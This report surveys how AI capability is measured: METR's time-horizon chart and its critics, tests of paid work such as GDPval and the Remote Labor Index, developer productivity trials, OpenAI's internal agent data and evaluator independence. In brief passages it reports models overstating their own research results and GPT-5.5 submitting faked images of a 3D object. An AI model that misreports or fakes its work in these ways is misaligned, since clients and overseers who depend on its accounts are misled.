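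Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is 4 × 0.25, or one hour. If β is 0.6, it is about 24 minutes.

| Task length | Chance of success if β = 1 | Chance of success if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |

Both cases resemble real models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons as 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 1. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. The 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon about fivefold, although METR changed the set of tasks in between. The difference in β may also be partly noise, because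 METR later found that using the same β for every model predicted results better.

The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models in their data. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, its attempts all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. A model that fails a task is therefore less likely to succeed on a retry than the 50% figure implies.

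### From 50 minutes to 12 hours

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes and that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, but had only a few models to judge by.

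METR kept adding models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's estimates for three of them, and METR's staff later gave estimates for two more.

| Model | Added | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | roughly half to double |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | roughly half to double |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | roughly half to double |
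| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

The first three intervals show the usual width for that period, not separate figures for each model. The intervals widened because few tasks were still hard enough for the models to fail. If a model succeeds at nearly everything under four hours, only longer tasks can show where its success rate falls to 50%, and METR had few of those. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number taking at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31. The new tasks narrowed the intervals, but the one for Opus 4.6 still covered a twelvefold range. Cotra (2026), who had recently joined METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour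 figure literally.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the best-known chart of AI progress and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the set took longer than 30 hours. METR added no new points to the chart for the next six months.

### What Kwa says people get wrong

Thomas Kwa was one of the original paper's main authors. Writing for METR in January 2026, he complained that many people overstated the precision of the estimates and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support.

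A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person five hours. The most basic mistake is to read it as how long the model can work alone. A model that succeeds usually takes far less time than a person would, and a model that runs for days without achieving anything could have a very short horizon. Many small jobs also don't count as one long task. METR says that 1,000 one-hour maths problems are one-hour tasks done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share them out.

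People also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon to a model. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, for instance because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. Opus 4.6's curve would put its 98% horizon at about a minute, but the curve is unreliable that far from its middle. Kwa estimates that to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. Even a perfect model couldn't reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were impossible.

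People also read too much into small differences. Kwa had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a set of tasks that happens to be too easy raises every model's measured horizon, but Kwa still saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

The horizon also applies only to the kind of task METR used. When METR's researchers tested other fields, they found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. In some fields the method does not work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark uses freelance programming jobs, whose prices ought to reflect the hours of work. But the prices did not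 predict whether a model would succeed, and Kwa did not know why.

Even in software, the hours reflect how long a task takes someone new to the job. METR compares its testers to new hires or freelancers because they start each task without knowing the code or the people who wrote it. A company's own programmer might finish much sooner.

Finally, doubling the horizon does not double the work that AI can take over. Even if a better model needs help half as often, its mistakes may be more complicated and take longer to fix. Kwa still defended the long-run trend, which he thought mattered more than any single model's score. In January he estimated that the horizon was doubling every six or seven months. At that rate, it would reach 167 working hours, or about a month, in 2030.

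### Were the right people timed?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin (2026) argues that METR's numbers are beyond repair, partly because the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores all of them, very few penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with anyone else. Witkin credits METR with listing these differences. Its researchers also rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and in the original paper no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

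Witkin's more damaging complaint concerns the people METR timed. In the original study, the tasks that take people more than about a minute came mostly from a collection called HCAST. METR used 97 HCAST tasks and 286 successful human attempts at them, or about three per task. METR recruited testers mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, so most testers could earn more by working slowly. METR also gave some tasks from its own code to both outside testers and the engineers who maintain that code, and the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster.

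METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the work. But it also ignores failed attempts, which shortens its estimates, since a tester giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes more than six hours. These errors do not cancel out exactly, and nobody knows what horizon a larger and better-chosen group of testers would produce.

METR's main defence is that the trend would hold even if its task times were badly wrong. If every task takes a tenth as long as METR thinks, every horizon is ten times too long, but the horizons still double just as often. Witkin replies that the errors may grow with the length of the task. Someone who already knows the code might not save much time on a two-minute job, but could save most of a day on a long one.

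This greatly affects the doubling time. Suppose METR's five-minute tasks do take five minutes, but its five-hour tasks would take a suitable specialist only one hour. Going from five minutes to five hours requires 5.9 doublings, while going from five minutes to one hour requires only 3.6. If models needed 41 months to cover that range, the doubling time would be about 11.5 months instead of seven. Progress could still be exponential, but much slower.

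Witkin also pointed out that METR's intervals left out uncertainty about how long the tasks took people. METR had never calculated intervals for these human times, and Witkin thought they would be enormous. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in the intervals for the models' horizons in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and published the code. The analysis allowed for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks that no tester had completed. The models' intervals grew by only 14%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

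The horizons themselves were less stable. If METR's testers were systematically too fast or too slow by as much as individual testers typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. A four-hour horizon could then be anything from 1 hour 45 minutes to a little over 9 hours.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they should, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. Witkin's suspicion about expertise would imply the opposite bias. Random errors in the human times evidently have little effect on the trend, but an error that changes with the length of the task could distort it substantially. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the additional data about the testers needed to settle this.

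### A curve that can punish success

Other doubts concern the statistics. In March 2026, METR removed a penalty on steep curves that its software had included by mistake. The penalty had made every curve slightly too flat and raised the horizons of the strongest models, and removing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR's Alexander Barry then looked for other modelling choices that might matter as much.

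In one of his checks, Barry took Opus 4.6's data and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. When the model does fail a few, the program has to flatten the whole curve to fit those failures, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer. Without the failures, the curve could be steeper, so the 50% horizon fell while the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

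Barry also checked whether models did better on published tasks, which might be in their training data. Witkin had estimated that nearly two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original study carried some risk of this. In the enlarged set, about 15% of tasks were public. Leaving them out usually changed a model's time horizon by only 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five or six machine learning problems accounted for nearly all of that drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the model was simply good at problems of that type.

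These are the main effects that Barry and ErnestScribbler found:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Remove the mistaken penalty | down by up to 20% for recent models |
| Fit a different curve | down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Use only unpublished tasks | usually within 5–10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 |
| Allow for noise in the task lengths | down by perhaps 30% for the best models, with 0–60% possible |
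| Count failed human attempts | up by 28–47% |

Most of these changes would leave a model's estimate inside its published interval, though mainly because the intervals are so wide. Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of the statistical choices.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption behind all these curves that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate each time the time humans need doubles. They let the data determine the shape of that relationship instead. Across the 228 tasks, difficulty rose fairly steadily up to about two minutes and again beyond 30 minutes, but hardly rose between those points. A typical 20-minute task was little harder for a model than a typical three-minute one.

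Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The models most affected are from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of them fell outside METR's original intervals. One possible reason for the flat stretch is that the time people take is a poor guide to difficulty on tasks this short. METR's staff watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that the testers often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

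Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, their estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart therefore seems to track something real about the models, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are representative and the human times meaningful, so their analysis doesn't answer Witkin. They also warn that the relationship could flatten out again, or become much steeper, on tasks longer than METR had tried.

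### The update of November 2026

METR released a new version on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They also say in the full title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. They added some tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended.

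On tasks that a program can check, the growth continued. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, versus just over threefold at the original seven-month pace. If horizons had kept to the original pace after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best models of September 2026 would have reached only five or six hours.

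The working-week figure is less precise than the 50 minutes METR started with, because it is hard to measure how long people take on very long tasks. At METR's original hourly rates, one attempt at a 40-hour task would cost $2,000 to $4,000 before bonuses, and many attempts would fail. METR also has to find experts willing to spend a week on a test. If it estimates the times instead, it adds more error at the task lengths the leading models have now reached. Barry found that METR's estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and that one in five was off by more than a factor of four.

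The models did worse at work that requires judgment. In one test, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, connects this gap to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

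The gap also supports a worry that Kwa raised in January. Developers can train their models on any kind of task that a program can score. All the tasks used to measure the time horizon were of that kind, so those tasks may show models at their best. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a longtime sceptic of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests. The weak results did not surprise him, and he thought researchers still had much more to do.

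Two other groups had already tested models on open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

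Each of these studies covers very few research problems, so replacing even one could have changed the results. Still, in all of them the models could write and run the code but struggled to produce research that experts thought was good. A time horizon based only on tasks that a program can score would not reflect this weakness.

### What the critics and METR both accept

METR and its critics agree on more than the tone of their argument suggests. Neither side denies that newer models succeed at many more of METR's tasks than older ones did, including tasks that take people much longer. Even Witkin, who thinks the chart supports no meaningful conclusions, says models sometimes complete long but contrived software tasks. Both sides also agree that these tasks are tidier than most paid work, that a 50% success rate is too low for many uses, and that any one model's horizon is uncertain.

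They do not all agree about the doubling time. Kwa, ErnestScribbler, and Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons on METR's tasks have grown exponentially, but Witkin doubts that the times recorded for humans are good enough to establish how fast. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, separately objects that models do far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than people would expect from the chart.

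Somebody trying to persuade a sceptic could therefore safely say that leading models can now complete much longer software tasks than they could in early 2025, provided the tasks are well specified and a program can check the result. The sceptic could reasonably reject the claim that AI can do a week of an employee's work, and Kwa would reject it too.

METR could test Witkin's main objection by timing people again on a sample of its short and long tasks, using specialists in the field who earn a fixed fee. If the specialists were about five times faster on both, the horizons would shrink but the doubling time would stay the same. If they were faster mainly on the long tasks, Witkin would be right that the chart exaggerates the pace.

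## Why do test scores and real work give different pictures?

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, so other researchers have tried to test models on paid work. Two such tests came out within weeks of each other in autumn 2025. OpenAI's researchers found that the best model matched or beat experienced professionals on nearly half of the tasks in their test. A team from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI found that the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. OpenAI wrote that leading models were approaching experts in the quality of their work. *Beyond the Hype*, an article from the United Nations University, said that AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work.

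### Two tests of paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy. OpenAI hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a report or a slide deck. On 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with the human's. The files were unlabeled, but graders could sometimes guess which was the model's because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

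For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) instead collected 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. An AI agent got each project's brief and input files and had to deliver the whole project. Three evaluators then decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the result in place of the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
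|---|---|---|
| Median human time | 5 hours (graded tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides, administration | Design, 3D models, architecture, video, audio, data |
| Time spent judging | Over an hour per comparison | 11 minutes on average |
| Best first result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5's first result | 39.0% | 1.7% |

Scores on both tests have risen. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals on 70.9% of GDPval tasks. The same model completed 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. The largest jump on the index came in July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported on three newer models. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed about 16%.

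*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, but the Center's own page also gives 15.8%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. The 16.1% figure is consistent with 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% with 38 out of all 240. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%, well ahead of the other models.

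### Where the gap comes from

GPT-5 took both tests in 2025, so the gap between 39.0% and 1.7% must come mostly from the tests themselves. Lenient grading by OpenAI is probably not the main reason, even though a model gets credit for a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost its comparison with a human's. About 29% of these ratings called the work bad or catastrophic, and the rest called it acceptable or even better than the human's. If all of GPT-5's wins were usable, then roughly four fifths of its work was good enough to use. OpenAI's rule was therefore stricter than asking whether the work was usable.

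On GDPval, two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, the evaluators' agreement rate was 94.4%, but two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues also checked every success again, which is a better safeguard.

Task length explains part of the gap. Models won less often on GDPval's longer tasks, and the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took people more than twice as long as GDPval's tasks. Within the Index, however, 新智元 reports that the time a project took a person poorly predicted whether an agent would fail. The link METR found between length and difficulty holds up well in software, but it seems not to hold across projects as varied as logos and floor plans.

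The kind of work matters more. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to test work beyond software, research and writing, where models already did fairly well. The agents they tested delivered eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and drew houses whose appearance changed from one view to the next. About 36% of the deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. The agents' successes were mostly in audio and images, but also included written reports and code for interactive charts, which are closer to GDPval's tasks.

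The Remote Labor Index also excludes back-end programming, which agents are good at, because evaluators could not easily inspect it on their web platform. A freelance market with more programming and less 3D design would have produced a higher score. To separate these causes properly, one group of graders would have to apply the same rule to both sets of tasks, and nobody has published such an experiment.

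The July results also depended on a better harness. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening files and sending work back until it accepted the work or the money ran out. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for each of the other two models, because Fable 5's text costs more. The rise from 2.5% to about 16% therefore reflects improvements in both the models and how they were used.

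Human judges were still necessary. AI judges that the Center had calibrated on older models overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D object, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed.

Both tests give complete instructions, which makes them easier in one respect than real work, where people often have to find out what the client wants and where the figures are. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Neither test includes talking to clients or working in a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests for Epoch AI. They expected progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness, but warned that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's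 work.

Epoch later tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65% on average. The score is the share of rubric points they earned, not the share of tasks they finished, and work that meets two thirds of the requirements still leaves a lot for someone else to do.

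### From good work to saved time

A model can produce good work without saving anyone much time, because somebody has to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the effect for a professional who asks a model once, reviews the result and does the task personally if it isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here T is the expected time, M the model's time, R the time for the review, w the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, and H the time the professional needs alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 0.39, so T comes to 360 minutes. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the professional, but using it would make the professional only 1.12 times faster. With the older GPT-4o, which had a w of only 0.125, the professional would have been slower than working alone.

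Even if the model's work were always good enough, the professional would be only about 3.6 times faster, because the review would still take 109 minutes. The estimate leaves out the consequences of serious errors that the reviewer misses. It also assumes that professionals start over when they reject a draft, which makes the model look less useful than it probably is.

### The programmers who thought they were faster

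Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure directly how AI use affects working time. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who maintain large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks from their own work, most of which they expected to take an hour or two, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

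The result is compatible with good benchmark scores from the same period. METR's time horizon compares models with people who are new to the code, whereas these programmers knew their code very well and had less to gain from help. Experienced professionals in the trial were also wrong about even the direction of the effect, which is a reason to distrust the testimonials that people on all sides of AI debate like to quote.

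The trial is now a historical result about early 2025 tools. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, written at the time, one participant found it plausible that AI had been a hindrance a few months before, but much harder to believe that newer models were. The participant thought it would be a mistake to cite the finding three months later, and had also held back from the trial some tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

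This kind of selection made the follow-up's results unreliable. METR started a new trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study. METR (2026) reported in a February update that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR did not think the estimates were reliable.

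Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users tended not to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Suppose a programmer has one task like that and nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. AI would cut the total time from 38 hours to 20, but a trial that included only the nine two-hour tasks would show no time saved.

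The tasks that programmers did submit also had problems. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

METR therefore considers it likely that the true speed-up was larger than its estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that recent models caused "material acceleration". But the trial cannot show how large the speed-up was, and Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned readers about posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% boost. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to allow for the missing people and tasks and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect.

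METR is considering other designs. It could give everyone the same tasks, so that nobody can withhold any, or pay more for a short, intense experiment. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none, but then even more of the AI enthusiasts would probably decline to take part.

### Novices in a laboratory

Tests and practice also give different pictures in biology. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Many people worried that such models could help untrained users do dangerous work.

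In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether language models made novices better at laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models or only the internet while attempting a series of tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used a model. Active Site published the results in early 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

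Four of the 77 people with models completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without, so the models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers combined the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

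The questions and the trial measured different things. A model can answer a laboratory question correctly while a novice using it does not know what to ask, cannot tell good advice from bad, or makes a mistake in the hands-on work. The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It provides little reassurance about the models of late 2026 or people who already have some training.

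### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Developers can also watch what happens when their own staff use agents. In November 2026, OpenAI published such data for its research organisation. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

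These figures are the shares of delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. They cover work that people wanted done, with its missing context and awkward code, so they avoid the main weakness of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers at OpenAI also complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents.

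The success rates are also only estimates. For its September report, OpenAI left out cases where its AI classifier could not tell whether the agent had succeeded. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, leaving out the unclear cases makes the rates too high.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the delegated work to half, the average success rate rises from 30% to 52%, even though the agents have not improved. Real agents did improve over those months, as their benchmark scores show, but better models probably do not explain all of the doubling from 23% to 46%.

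OpenAI's researchers can choose to delegate the tasks they expect agents to do well, so the agents' success rates probably overstate how well they would do across all the research work. METR's trial, by contrast, probably understated AI's value, because its programmers held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most. But as OpenAI's researchers come to trust agents more, they may delegate harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

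### Naam's 33-fold gap

Ramez Naam bases his objection to METR's chart on these data and similar data from Google. He compared time horizons at an 80% success rate. Since METR had no reliable figures for the newest models, he estimated their benchmark horizons from their ECI scores. For the models that OpenAI and Google use internally, these estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, as the horizons in the companies' own data.

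Naam also compared the companies' figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models of September. The estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that models reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google.

A rough calculation shows how the OpenAI figure can be so low. It assumes typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks, which had success rates of 46% and 35%. Because success falls slowly between these two points, fitting METR's formula to them gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours but an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is close to Naam's, but it lies far outside the range of the two points, so small errors in them could change it a lot.

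Naam's article records three objections: that the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. Such a lead might matter for the 133-fold comparison, which uses the best models available, but it cannot explain the 33-fold gap, because both horizons in that comparison are for the same models.

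Impossible tasks could matter a great deal. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug on a machine it cannot reach, or to make an idea work that was never going to work. METR tries to remove such tasks from its tests, but real work is full of them. If they are equally common among short and long tasks, the same rough calculation gives these horizons for the tasks that can be done:

| Share of delegated tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
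|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be about five times as long, which is a large correction but much too small to close a 33-fold gap.

The two horizons may also be based on how long tasks take different people. METR uses the times of newcomers to the code, who took at least five times as long as its maintainers, while OpenAI may use the time a researcher who already knows the company's systems would need. In that case, a two-hour task at OpenAI could count as 10 hours or more on METR's scale, and much of the gap would come from whose time is measured. Outside programmers could settle this by timing themselves on a sample of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate.

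Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. Researchers' growing willingness to delegate hard tasks might explain this, but using the wrong kind of hours would not, since that would affect both months equally. Naam wants more companies to publish data like OpenAI's, and criticises Anthropic for having METR redact the most telling evidence from its recent assessment of the company.

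Anyone who reads METR's chart and expects to hand over week-long projects will be disappointed, whether because the tasks are messy, because they are impossible, or because the hours are the wrong kind. But Naam's data cannot show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, or that the models are 33 times less able than their scores suggest.

### What each kind of evidence can support

These studies support different claims, and people often cite one of them for a claim that needs another:

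| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| A model can produce professional work from complete instructions | Blind comparison, as in GDPval |
| An agent can deliver a whole project that a client would accept | Finished projects, as in the Remote Labor Index |
| AI makes people faster or more successful | A randomised trial with current models |
| Agents often finish the work that people choose to give them | Company records |
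| People value the tools or feel faster with them | A survey |

Company records cover far more kinds of work than any trial, but they include only what people decided to delegate. In a report on its own survey, METR (2026) made a similar point about data from wide use, calling it cheap and broad but hard to interpret. It considered surveys useful despite their flaws, including respondents' trouble with complex questions about numbers. For example, researchers could survey accountants about which tasks they now refuse to do without AI, and the answers would help explain who drops out of a trial.

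A firm could avoid some of these problems when testing whether AI would help close its monthly books. It could give all its accountants the records of the same past months, for which it already knows the correct results, and decide at random who may use the model for each month. Nobody could keep awkward months out of the test, and the firm would count both the time people spent checking and the errors they missed.

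## Who runs the evaluations, and can others check them?

Only OpenAI can count how often its researchers' agents succeed, and outsiders have to trust its count. Testing AI models takes money and access, and evaluators often get one or both from a company or government with an interest in the result. The results may still be right, but people who dislike them will want to know who paid for the tests and whether anyone else can check the results.

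| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, such as OpenAI | The company | The company | The scores it chooses to publish |
| Nonprofits, such as METR | Donors, and companies that supply free use of models | Developers, for unreleased models and internal data | Methods and conclusions, sometimes redacted |
| Academics | Universities and grants, sometimes companies | Nobody, for public models | A paper, often with code and data |
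| Commercial rankers, such as Arena | Customers, including developers they rank | Developers, for unreleased models | Rankings and some of the data |
| Government institutes, such as AISI | Taxpayers | Developers, mostly by voluntary agreement | The reports it chooses to publish |

Developers publish most of their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Some system cards also include findings from outsiders, but these may depend heavily on the developer. METR (2026) contributed a summary to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic did not pay for the work but could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

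In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer Gyges concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit a company, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

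METR does criticise Anthropic despite these ties. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. It found the evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. The review shows some independence of judgement, but it doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority, because METR cannot force Anthropic to show it anything.

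### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a private benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best models solved about 2%. The next month, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

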